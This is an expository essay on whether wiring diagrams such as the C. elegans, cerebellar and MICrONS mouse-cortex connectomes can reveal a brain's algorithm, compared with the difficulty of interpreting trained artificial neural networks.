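# Inferring a brain's algorithm from its wiring, and how this compares with interpreting artificial neural networks

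## What a wiring diagram shows and what finding the algorithm would mean

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. Neuroscientists have had a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for decades, and have since worked on maps of the fruit fly and pieces of the mouse brain. They hope to learn from these maps how a nervous system turns what an animal senses into what it does. People who study artificial neural networks have a similar task and far better access, since they can read every number in the network, but they still find it hard to explain how the network works. How much we can learn about a brain from a wiring map depends on what the map contains and on what "the brain's algorithm" means.

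### Neurons, connections and activity

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along a longer fibre called an axon. When enough input arrives within a short time, the voltage across the cell's membrane jumps and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other cells, and usually triggers a release of chemicals there. The chemicals make the receiving cell more likely to spike at an excitatory synapse and less likely at an inhibitory one. Synapses also differ in connection strength, which is how strongly activity in one neuron changes activity in the other. The network's dynamics are how the activity of all its neurons changes over time.

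The word "connectome" dates from 2005, according to Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*. The neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts, writing in Nautilus, describes how Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard makes a connectome, or wiring diagram. A machine cuts brain tissue into sections 30 nanometres thick and lays them on a tape. An electron microscope with 61 beams photographs the sections, and software then follows each axon and dendrite from one image to the next. The wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain would take up about two exabytes, or two billion gigabytes. Because the tissue is dead, the diagram shows which cells connect but not how their activity changes over time. The number and size of the synapses give some clue to their strength.

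Some pieces of wiring explain what a neuron responds to. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, an introductory essay, gives the example of the retina, where one patch of light receptors excites a neuron and nearby patches inhibit it, so the neuron detects contrast. A rough formula for its response is *a* × (light at the centre) − *b* × (light around it). If *a* and *b* are equal, uniform light cancels out and the cell responds only to a difference between centre and surround. If *b* is close to zero, it responds to brightness at the centre. A drawing of the connections would look the same in both cases, so the explanation depends on the signs and strengths of the synapses as well as on which cells connect. The essay counts all of this as "wiring", down to the ion channels in the membrane, which is more than a connectome covers.

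Artificial networks developed from a simplified model of these cells. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A modern artificial neuron takes in several numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the total through a simple function *f*. Its output is *y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where each weight represents the strength of a connection. A common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, each feeding its outputs to the next, and a large language model has billions of weights. It is still unclear how much biology such a unit can leave out. Andrew Saxe, a computational neuroscientist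 at Oxford, told Guitchounts that researchers "just don't know what the important level of detail is".

### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for explaining a machine that processes information comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who described a supermarket cash register at three levels as an example (Marr, 1982).

The top level describes the problem the device solves and why it is the right problem. The register adds prices because addition is the only operation that meets these expectations shoppers have of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price.

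The middle level is the algorithm, the steps by which a system turns its inputs into its outputs, described apart from the parts that carry them out. An algorithm needs a representation to work on. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101, and the choice affects which steps are easy. To add 37 and 5 in binary, a person writes 100101 above 000101 and works from right to left, counting the ones in each column, including any carried 1. If the count is odd, the person writes 1 below, and otherwise 0. If the count is two or more, the person also carries a 1 to the next column. The rightmost column has two ones, which gives 0 and a carry. The next has only the carried 1, which gives 1. Continuing to the left produces 101010, which is 42.

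The lowest level is the physical implementation. A child can follow the column rule with a pencil. A machine made of gears can follow it with a two-position wheel for each column and a catch that pushes the next wheel forward whenever a wheel turns from 1 back to 0. In a chip, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0, and a small group of transistors in each column produces the digit and the carry. Pencil marks, gears and transistors have almost nothing physical in common, but the same description of the steps fits them all. One problem can also have several algorithms. For example, someone could add 5 to 37 by counting up five times, and faster chips work out the carries for several columns at once.

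Finding the gear machine's algorithm would mean inferring the column rule from the gears. A drawing of every tooth and axle would help, but its reader would still have to work out that a wheel's position stands for a digit. Marr put neuroanatomy mainly at the level of physical implementation. He thought recordings from neurons could also reveal something about representation, but he urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from them, particularly before one has a clear idea of what problem the system is solving. As Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out, his levels are levels of analysis, not of size, so a map of an entire brain, described as cells and synapses, is still at the level of implementation.

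Steven Byrnes argues in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* that the brain runs an algorithm in the way a mechanical adder does, with no separation between hardware and software. He describes what this would mean in a way that could, in principle, be tested. He estimates that about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the human central nervous system handle physical or chemical input and output. On his account, a fast enough computer running the right program could replace the rest and the person would get on as well as before, whereas no program could replace a spleen. Readers objected that the essay never properly defines "algorithm", and that engineers usually start from a formal description and build a machine to match, which evolution did not do. Byrnes answered that an eye works by the principles of optics although nobody wrote them down first. If his argument succeeds, it establishes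 that there is an algorithm to find, but not how complicated it is.

### The learning rule and the learned computation

"The brain's algorithm" can mean either the learning rule, by which experience changes connection strengths, or the learned computation, which is what the network does with its inputs once learning has set those strengths. Much of the argument about simplicity depends on which meaning people intend.

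In artificial networks the two are easy to tell apart. During training, a program runs an example through the network, measures the error *E* in the output, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The same rule replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits the training and running of a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and Karpathy remarks that "everything else is just efficiency". Willison's *nanochat* describes a larger Karpathy project of about 8,000 lines, which produces a model that can hold a conversation after some four hours of training on rented machines, at a cost of about $100. At larger scale, this kind of program produces billions of weights, whose values are not in the code because they come from the data.

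Lillicrap and Kording (2019) base an argument about brains on this gap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand in a course, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew could say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They explain the difference by compressibility, meaning how short a description can be while still doing the job. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object encodes facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them, and no short rule generates such facts. Lillicrap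 and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains, so the rules of development and learning may be much easier to understand than the connection strengths they produce.

A short set of instructions can also produce opaque behaviour without any training data. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of very small computer programs that run forever, and its author suspects that nobody could ever find out why some of them don't stop.

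The claim that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, uses a common algorithm can mean several things. Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, discussed whether a small number of algorithms might do most of the important work in human thinking. Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at MIT, replied that all cortical areas might run the same computation from moment to moment, share only a learning rule and end up with different computations, or share only an interface through which they communicate. He found the common computation the least plausible and the common interface the most plausible. He counted even 20 or 30 basic processes as a small number, since researchers could still hope to understand them all.

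Other writers combine the two meanings. In a mailing-list post titled *sciam blog article*, Smigrodzki (2016) proposed that one fairly uniform algorithm governs both how the cortex works in the short term and how it rewires itself in the long term.

### What an investigator can do to a network

Whichever meaning is at issue, investigators have five basic ways of getting at it.

- They can map the network, as Lichtman's laboratory does.
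- They can record its activity. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put electrodes into the primary visual areas of animals' brains and found that a given cell responds to lines of a particular orientation. Guitchounts collected 13 trillion numbers from the visual areas of rats, and these cover a tiny part of what goes on in a whole brain.
- They can stimulate it. Surgeons apply current to the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of the seizures. In some regions the patient then reports sights, sounds or touches, and in others a muscle moves involuntarily.
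- They can ablate parts of it, which means removing or silencing them to see what changes. Injury does the same by accident. Damage to the rearmost part of the cortex causes blindness in people with healthy eyes. One patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks could describe a glove as a continuous surface with five pouches and had no idea what it was.
- They can simulate it, by giving a computer the measured connections together with equations for the neurons, filling in the unmeasured quantities by assumption or fitting, and comparing the result with the animal.

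All of these also work on artificial networks, where they are easy and nearly exact. An experimenter can delete any neuron, put it back and run the same input again.

### The repetition argument

Under a microscope, much of the cortex looks alike from one area to the next. In 1978, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle concluded from this that the cortex repeatedly performs one basic operation on whatever input it receives. This hypothesis is called cortical uniformity, and its broader form is that all areas run variants of one circuit or one learning rule. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the idea of a single learning algorithm back to Mountcastle and contrasts it with the view that evolution assembled the brain from many specialised mechanisms. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, is the best-known advocate of uniformity today. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview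 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the cortex as "a very repetitive circuit" that runs a very repetitive algorithm and can apply it to many different problems.

An argument about wiring diagrams builds on this picture:

1. The cortex repeats one circuit.
2. A repeated circuit implies a simple algorithm.
3. A simple algorithm would be visible to anyone who reads the wiring.

If all three premises are true, a good enough map of a small piece of cortex should give the algorithm away.

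Critics reply that nobody has found a simple algorithm, so the algorithm is not simple. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) write in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* that after forty years researchers still do not agree on what the supposed common computation is. They suggest that the cortex may contain varied building blocks, with circuits for recognising patterns in one place and for holding items in memory or putting actions in order in another. A critic can therefore keep premise 3 and argue that a simple algorithm would have been found by now, and that since none has, premise 1 or premise 2 must be false.

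One can also doubt premise 3 and keep the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, took roughly this position in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* quotes and criticises. He said that the human genome is about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and that the cortex, with its 52 areas on each side, does not look very complicated. He still called it "very mysterious" and guessed that building something like it would take about a thousand deep mathematical insights.

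Choosing among these positions requires answering several questions first. Does the cortex repeat one circuit, and if so, is what repeats a computation or only a way of learning? How many different computations could a single wiring diagram support? Can investigators use their usual methods to recover the algorithm of a system whose workings are already known? What have they learned by stimulating the worm's mapped nervous system, and how closely do simulations built from the wiring of flies and mice match the living animals? Why is it so hard to record a brain's activity in detail, and how much does complete access to language models help the people who study them? Could engineers build intelligence by combining larger functional units, each described by the job it does, without first finding the algorithm in the wiring?

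## Anatomy: does repeated wiring point to a simple algorithm?

The repetition argument begins with how the cortex looks under a microscope. Anatomists can now measure much of what Mountcastle could only see, and their results bear on all three of the argument's premises.

### How uniform is the cortex?

Mountcastle took the repeated unit to be the column, a bundle of cells running through the depth of the sheet. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, estimated that the larger kind of column has about 60,000 cells and a thousand times as many connections, most of them no longer than a couple of millimetres. The columns are not exactly alike, but on the uniform view their differences matter little. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann used differences in the density and mix of cells to divide the cortex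 into areas, and his numbering is still in use.

Sixty thousand cells are too many to serve as an explanation, so Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin looked for a smaller circuit inside the column. They recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while stimulating the incoming fibres, and saw a brief excitation followed by a long inhibition. In 1991 they published a model that reproduced this response with only three populations: excitatory cells in the upper layers, excitatory cells in the lower layers, and inhibitory cells. All three receive input from the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, and all three connect to one another. The thalamus supplies few of the synapses, but the excitatory cells amplify its signal by exciting each other until the slower inhibition suppresses them. This model, called the canonical microcircuit, is the best-known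 candidate for the circuit that the cortex repeats.

The scheme's diagram of boxes and arrows does not determine whether the circuit amplifies its input or passes it on unchanged. Suppose an excitatory population with activity *r* receives an input *I*, feeds a fraction *α* of its activity back to itself, and receives inhibition equal to a fraction *β* of that activity. Then *r* = *I* + *αr* − *βr*, which gives *r* = *I*/(1 − *α* + *β*). With *α* = 0.8, the circuit multiplies its input by five if there is no inhibition (*β* = 0) and passes it on unchanged if *β* = 0.8.

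Surgery on newborn animals supplied a different kind of evidence. A team led by Mriganka Sur rerouted fibres from the eyes of ferrets into the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing, and cut the fibres that bring sound there. As Dean and colleagues recount, the auditory cortex then received visual signals, and its cells began to respond to particular line orientations and directions of movement. The area also developed an orderly map of the visual field, and the ferrets could use the area to perform visual tasks. In 1989 Christine Métin and Douglas Frost had sent visual input to the touch area of hamsters and found some of the same kinds of response.

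These animals did not have normal vision. The layout of preferred orientations in the ferrets' auditory cortex was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, perhaps because the tissue kept some bias from its original role. Michael Nielsen notes in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online neural networks textbook, that the behavioural tests covered only very coarse aspects of sight, such as telling apart lights that flashed from different directions.

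The experiments support a shared way of learning more directly than a shared computation, because the surgery changed what the cells responded to. They don't show what that way of learning is. Saxe and colleagues, whose 2011 work Dean and colleagues discuss, tried several existing learning algorithms and found that all gave similar results, with none obviously better. They also limited their claim to the primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first reach the cortex. Dean and colleagues generally favour the single-algorithm hypothesis, but they grant that planning a sequence of actions in the frontal cortex seems to need more sophisticated inference than any of these algorithms provides.

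Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd reviewed the differences between areas in 2015 and took a position between the two camps. They argued that cortical neurons belong to a small number of main classes with similar connections everywhere, and that each area modifies this common pattern. They compared this with serial homology, the relation among the vertebrae of a spine. Marblestone, who had joined Marcus and Dean in arguing against uniformity, made a similar comparison in his exchange with Karnofsky. He said that related programmes of gene expression build the hand and the foot, and he would bet that the cortex is like that too. Evolution can copy a structure and then alter the copy, and the alterations might not show at the scale where the cortex looks uniform. Marblestone also pointed out that nobody could check this in 2016, because no detailed connectome covered several areas of cortex.

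In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues reported sorting about 24,000 individual cells into 133 types according to which genes were active in them. The cells came from two distant areas of the mouse cortex, one visual and one involved in movement. Nearly all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most of the excitatory types occurred in only one. Since excitatory cells carry most of the signals from one area to another, this is a sizeable departure from one repeated circuit, though the broad classes that Harris and Shepherd describe still hold.

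Even the same area can differ between species. Bopp, da Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons*, note that cells with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys. In rodents these columns seem to be absent, and cells with different preferences are mixed together. They infer that the wiring of the upper layers must differ too. Douglas and Martin worked on cats, while the largest cortical connectome comes from a mouse, so results from one may not apply to the other.

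The cortex therefore repeats a plan, with variations between areas and species. Whether these variations are minor depends on how much they change what the circuit computes, which we cannot tell from how the tissue looks.

### Identical cells with different contents

Suppose the wiring is completely uniform, as in a chip with 100 identical cells. Each cell has two input wires and one output wire, all of which can be on (1) or off (0). The cell looks up its output in an internal table of four bits, one for each combination of inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). If the table is 0001, the output is on only when both inputs are on (AND). If it is 0111, the output is on when at least one input is on (OR). Four bits allow 2⁴ = 16 different tables, so the 100 cells have 16¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10¹²⁰, all with the same wiring diagram.

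A circuit of three cells shows that the same wiring can compute different things. Suppose cells A and B both read the same two outside wires, and cell C reads A and B. A has the table 0111, so it is on unless both wires are off. B has the table 1110, so it is on unless both wires are on. C has the table 0001, so it is on only when A and B are both on, which happens when exactly one of the two wires is on. If C's table changes to 0111 while the connections stay the same, C no longer detects anything. It is always on, because at least one of A and B is on whatever the input.

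Some of the 10¹²⁰ settings perform the same computation. A network with two input wires and one output wire can only compute one of 16 functions, however many cells lie in between. But if each of the 100 cells has its own pair of inputs and its own output, every setting gives different behaviour. Engineers use chips much like this, called field-programmable gate arrays, which consist largely of repeated look-up tables that the customer fills in.

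Repetition does guarantee simplicity when the contents repeat along with the wiring. If all 100 cells must hold the same table, the number of settings falls from 10¹²⁰ to 16. Convolutional networks, artificial networks used to recognise images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Modellers make a similar assumption about the fly's repeated visual columns. In the cortex, the question is whether connection strengths also repeat from place to place. A synapse isn't a four-bit table, and its size in a connectome gives some clue to its strength, so the example proves only that uniform wiring need not mean a simple computation. The ferrets give a reason to think it often doesn't, since their auditory cortex came to do different things with different input.

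### A shared way of learning

All 100 cells could share a procedure for filling in their tables, such as flipping the bit a cell has just looked up whenever its output is wrong. That rule fits in one sentence, but the finished chip also holds 400 bits that came from its training, and someone who knew only the rule would not know those bits.

Marblestone suggested to Karnofsky that the brain might have one general and powerful rule for adjusting connections across many layers, roughly equivalent to the error-reducing rule that trains artificial networks. This could still produce variety, because different regions would use the rule to reduce different kinds of error. He also warned that the whole brain need not be uniform even if the cortex is. The basal ganglia seem to be heavily involved in decisions and learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information over long distances, and the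 hippocampus in memory and navigation. Hawkins regards the hippocampus as the top layer of the cortex's own hierarchy, but there is no consensus on that.

A shared rule may also need different settings in different places. The forum post *My computational framework for the brain* gives the example of someone who has seen A and B followed by C. The number of repetitions it should take before the person expects C depends on how regular the patterns are, and so does how much two exceptions after 72 repetitions should weaken that expectation. This regularity presumably differs between vision and movement control. The post also assumes that the genome specifies a rough plan of connections between cortical regions, which learning later refines. Even if the cortex is uniform in this sense, a full description of it would include the plan and all the settings.

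Lillicrap and Kording argue that the rule is still the right thing to look for. They point out that researchers who publish a successful network describe its architecture, the error it minimises and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Other researchers can use that description to reproduce the network or adapt it to other tasks. A list of the finished weights would be much less useful, because it works only for the task the network already performs. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These attempts could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and a person could not understand even the shrunken networks in any meaningful sense.

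Many neuroscientists hope for a description somewhere between the rule and the weights. They usually compare this to summarising the motion of a gas's atoms by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of events from the animal's whole life. They allow that brains might have features, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks. Still, they advise people who make connectomes to concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and to spend less effort on exactly which neuron connects to which, because that is probably learned.

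One objection to this advice is that a learning rule explains nothing about a particular brain without an account of what that brain learned from. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this objection by asking whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet. The review also suggests that shorter descriptions may exist, because only certain sets of weights perform well on real images, and those sets may share an essential property that nobody has yet identified. Lillicrap and Kording answer the objection by dividing any theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data.

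Even if a short description exists, it may be hard to find. The rule that trains an artificial network is easy to understand because engineers wrote it down, but nobody has done this for the brain's rule. Saxe's comparison also suggests that several rules can leave much the same traces in the cells.

### How much the genome can specify

The size of the genome is the best general reason to expect a compact description. Nielsen develops this argument by comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes, which differ at roughly 125 million of about 3 billion positions. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nielsen supposes, for the sake of argument, that half of these bits concern the brain. English text carries about one bit per letter, so 125 million bits correspond to some 25 million words, about 30 times the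 length of the King James Bible. A group of specialists could perhaps master that much, though no single person could.

Nielsen estimates that listing the connections in a human brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, assuming 100 trillion connections and ten numbers to describe each. That is more than half a billion times his figure for the genes. The gap remains huge without his guess about chimpanzees, because the entire human genome comes to 6 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of his estimate for the connections. The genome therefore cannot list the brain's wiring in detail and must specify something more general, from which development and learning produce the rest.

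Chris Hallquist argues in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* that the brain's innate structure is probably complicated and different from region to region. In the visual cortex, a cell can detect a line of a given orientation because it receives input from several contrast-detecting cells whose positions on the retina form a line. Hallquist expects cells further along to combine such signals in more and more complex ways. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues found a cell in a patient's medial temporal lobe that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Such a cell must be the product of learning, since the brain has no room for an innate cell for everyone a person might meet. But cells like it do not occur everywhere in the brain, so Hallquist infers that this region has some special structure that lets it learn such things. He reasons the same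 way about Broca's area, where damage leaves patients struggling to produce sentences they can still understand, and Wernicke's area, where damage leaves them producing fluent nonsense.

Some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. He quotes at length Sacks's account of the patient with the glove, but Sacks privately admitted to inventing details in his case histories. The locations of the language areas are much better established, but location is weak evidence about wiring. Two regions could differ in function because they have different circuits or because the same circuit receives different signals, and the ferret experiments show that input can strongly influence what a region does.

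Nielsen considers Marvin Minsky's version of the same kind of evidence. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that the brain consists of hundreds of parts with different architectures and that "the trick is that there is no trick". Nielsen replies that varied parts can still follow from common principles, as the motions of planets and comets both follow from gravity. He admits that this shows only that a simple algorithm remains possible. He favors one mainly as a research strategy, because optimists try more things and so discover more. He doubts that anyone will ever write an artificial intelligence in under a thousand lines of code.

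The genome argument and Hallquist's argument are partly about different things. A small genome limits how complicated a newborn's learning machinery can be, but not how complicated the adult brain can be, since the adult brain also contains what the person has learned from outside. Hallquist could be right that each region's learning machinery is specialised, and Nielsen could still be right that people could master a description of all of it, because six billion bits leave room for a great many specialised regions.

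### What the cerebellum's wiring gave away

Sometimes the wiring makes the algorithm plain. One case in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* is a group of cells that locate sounds. Each cell responds when signals from both ears reach it at the same moment, and the fibres from the ears to the cells differ in length. If a sound reaches the left ear first, the two signals coincide at a cell whose fibre from the left is longer by enough to offset the delay. Anyone who saw the different lengths and knew that the animal was locating sounds could work out the method. Hallquist says such clear cases are relatively rare.

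A larger test is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. It has few types of neuron, and its surface layer, the cerebellar cortex, has a much simpler layout than the cerebral cortex. Mossy fibres bring in signals and excite granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain. Granule cell axons rise towards the surface, split in two and run as long parallel fibres through the flat, branching dendrites of Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell also receives input from a single climbing fibre, which winds around its dendrites. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex.

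David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 both interpreted this layout as a learning machine. In their theories, the granule cells recode incoming signals so that similar patterns are easier to tell apart, and the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal that changes the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. *Random innervation of cerebellar Purkinje cells* (Holtrup, Khajeh and Lee, 2026) gives a modern version in a few lines. The activity of the granule cells is *g* = max(0, *Jx* − *θ*), where *x* is the pattern on the mossy fibres, *J* holds the connection strengths, and *θ* is a threshold that keeps most granule cells silent. The Purkinje cell fires if the weighted sum *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … is above zero. After a mistake, each weight changes in proportion to −*g* × *ε*, where the error *ε* is 1 if the cell fired wrongly and −1 if it wrongly stayed silent. Only the weights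 of active fibres change, because *g* is zero for the others.

A small example shows why the recoding helps. Suppose the Purkinje cell should fire only when exactly one of two mossy fibres is active. Without recoding this is impossible, because if each fibre alone pushes the total above zero, the two together do too. Adding a granule cell that is active only when both fibres are makes it possible. Suppose the weights start at 1 and 1 for the separate signals and 0 for the joint one, and each correction changes the weights of the active inputs by 0.5. When both fibres are active, the cell wrongly fires, so the weights fall to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The total is still positive, so they fall again to 0, 0 and −1. The cell is now wrongly silent when only one fibre is active. One correction for each fibre brings the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which give the right answer in every case. The negative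 weight represents inhibition that reaches the Purkinje cell through small inhibitory neurons.

*Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* describes a wide consensus on the recoding half of the theory, that the granule cells turn their input into a code with more dimensions and fewer active cells. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, built models of this layer, varied the wiring, and measured how quickly a simple classifier learned from the layer's output. When the incoming patterns overlapped in space, separating them depended on each granule cell having few inputs, as real granule cells do.

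Marr and Albus reasoned from the same anatomy but disagreed about how the circuit learns. Marr supposed that the climbing fibre strengthens the synapses that are active along with it, and Albus that it weakens them. No map of the connections could have settled the question, but later experiments on living cells favoured weakening.

Connectomics has since corrected the classic theories' assumption that a Purkinje cell receives a synapse from every parallel fibre within reach. Holtrup and colleagues examined 4,485 parallel fibres in a block of mouse cerebellum and counted a "touch" wherever a fibre passed within 160 nanometres of a Purkinje cell's dendrite. The typical cell had 947 touches and formed synapses at only about half of them. To test whether the connections were selective, they compared the wiring with a null model in which a coin toss decides whether each touch becomes a synapse.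 The two matched closely. The set of fibres connected to one Purkinje cell barely predicted which fibres connected to its neighbour, and when a fibre touched the same cell at two places, a synapse at one did not make a synapse at the other more likely.

Their preprint proposes a use for this randomness. Groups of Purkinje cells send their output to the same targets, and if every cell sampled every fibre, the cells in a group would be copies of one another. Random sampling gives them different information, so a majority vote can cancel individual mistakes. In the simulations, this benefit appeared only after Holtrup and colleagues added a term to the classic learning rule. The term makes cells that are more active than their group lose more synaptic strength. A better wiring diagram thus led them to propose a change to the learning rule, but the evidence for that change comes from simulations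 and indirect observations of synapses.

The inputs to granule cells look less random. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found that granule cells shared fewer inputs from the same mossy fibre than their positions would predict by chance. But in 2023, Tri Nguyen and colleagues had reported that granule cells shared inputs more often than in random models. Nguyen's group had also seen signs of selective wiring between nearby granule cells and Purkinje cells. Holtrup and colleagues, using the same block of tissue, can reproduce those signs with a random model that allows for a higher rate of connection. An editorial, *Cerebellar computations across the lifespan*, describes the emerging picture as structured input and probabilistic output, which looks premature given these disagreements.

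Physiologists have found ordered connections where the wiring map suggests random ones. Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, stimulated granule cells with light and recorded the effect on Purkinje cells and other targets. The effective connections formed patterns that recurred across animals and did not strictly follow anatomical boundaries. The two results are compatible if some synapses are present but have little effect, because the pattern would then be in the strengths of the synapses.

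The cerebellum is the strongest support for the idea that regular wiring can reveal an algorithm. But Marr and Albus already knew that the cerebellum was involved in movement, and they extracted a proposal about learning. Their theory does not specify what a particular Purkinje cell in a particular animal has learned to do.

### MICrONS: mapping a cubic millimetre to find algorithms

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS programme (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) later set out to get close to that. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it in the hope of reverse-engineering the cortex's algorithms, as the repetition argument suggests is possible, and using them to improve machine learning.

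*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the teams made the map. The block came from one mouse, measured about 1.3 by 0.9 by 0.8 millimetres, and included parts of four visual areas. At Baylor College of Medicine, the mouse watched film clips and artificial patterns while a microscope recorded flashes from a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Fourteen sessions covered an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 sections. This took 12 days, with people working around the clock to stop the machine if it began to lose sections. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the sections. A group at Princeton reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses from the images.

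*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports the most general result so far. Ding, Fahey and colleagues asked whether excitatory cells that respond to the same things are more likely to form synapses. A cell can only connect to cells that its axon reaches, so for each sending neuron they compared three groups: its actual partners, cells whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse, and cells in the same region that the axon never came near. They measured how similar two cells were by correlating their responses to a large set of films. The mouse had not seen enough films for this, so they used a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict how each recorded cell would respond to new films.

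Connected cells had the most similar responses, followed by cells that were within reach but not connected, and then by cells out of reach. This pattern, called like-to-like, held within and between visual areas and in both directions along the visual pathway. Ding and colleagues also separated what a cell responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run near cells similar in either respect, but among the cells within reach, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely.

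They also found that the partners of a single cell resembled each other more than the like-to-like rule predicts. The effects are small. For example, larger synapses tended to join more similar cells, but the reported correlation was only 0.032. They did not reproduce every earlier finding. Among the upper-layer cells of the primary visual area, connected pairs did not have more similar preferred orientations than unconnected ones, possibly because this part of the area happened to favour certain orientations.

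This supports uniformity, because one rule held across several layers and areas. But all the areas were visual, so the finding doesn't show whether the rule also holds in areas for hearing, planning or language.

The rule is also weaker evidence about the algorithm than it might seem. Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial network with 1,000 internal units to classify simple images. After training, it had both the like-to-like pattern and the extra similarity among partners. Deleting like-to-like connections harmed the network's performance more than deleting random connections of the same strength, so the pattern helps the network classify images. But like-to-like wiring also appears by design in Hopfield networks, a much older model of memory, and it would follow from any rule that strengthens synapses between cells that are active together. We therefore can't infer a mouse's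 learning rule from finding this wiring in its brain.

Inhibitory cells bring back the problem of the 100 tables. Neuroscientists long thought that these cells connect to almost everything nearby without much selection. Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex*, measured the strengths of such connections in the mouse visual cortex. Cells of a common inhibitory type most strongly inhibited the excitatory cells that strongly excited them and responded to similar visual stimuli. A diagram showing only which cells connect would look like a dense tangle, and the specificity would appear only once the strengths were added. In places, which cells connect is also selective. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), in *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, analysed the MICrONS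 map and found large groups of neurons linked in patterns that chance does not explain, with signals tending to flow through them in one direction.

As for the programme's original purpose, Bae and colleagues list no machine-learning algorithm derived from the wiring. The findings they list are about cell types, connectivity and how cells combine information across the visual field. Ideas moved mainly from machine learning to neuroscience. Artificial networks traced the cells through the images, and the digital twin combines existing machine-learning designs with weights fitted to recorded activity. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes this model, which relates the cells' responses to their anatomy but was not built from a wiring diagram.

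It is too early to conclude that the map contains no algorithm. The like-to-like analysis followed the outgoing connections of only 148 neurons, because people still have to correct the computer's tracing of each axon by hand. Even this sample involved more than a metre and a half of axons and dendrites. A larger sample may still not be enough if the cortex repeats a learning rule, because a learning rule describes how synapses change, and the MICrONS map records one mouse's synapses at one moment.

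## Theory: why one wiring diagram fits many computations

Even a perfect map of every synapse in the MICrONS block would leave out several quantities that determine what its neurons do. Theorists can test how much these quantities matter by simulating networks in which they keep the connections fixed and change everything else.

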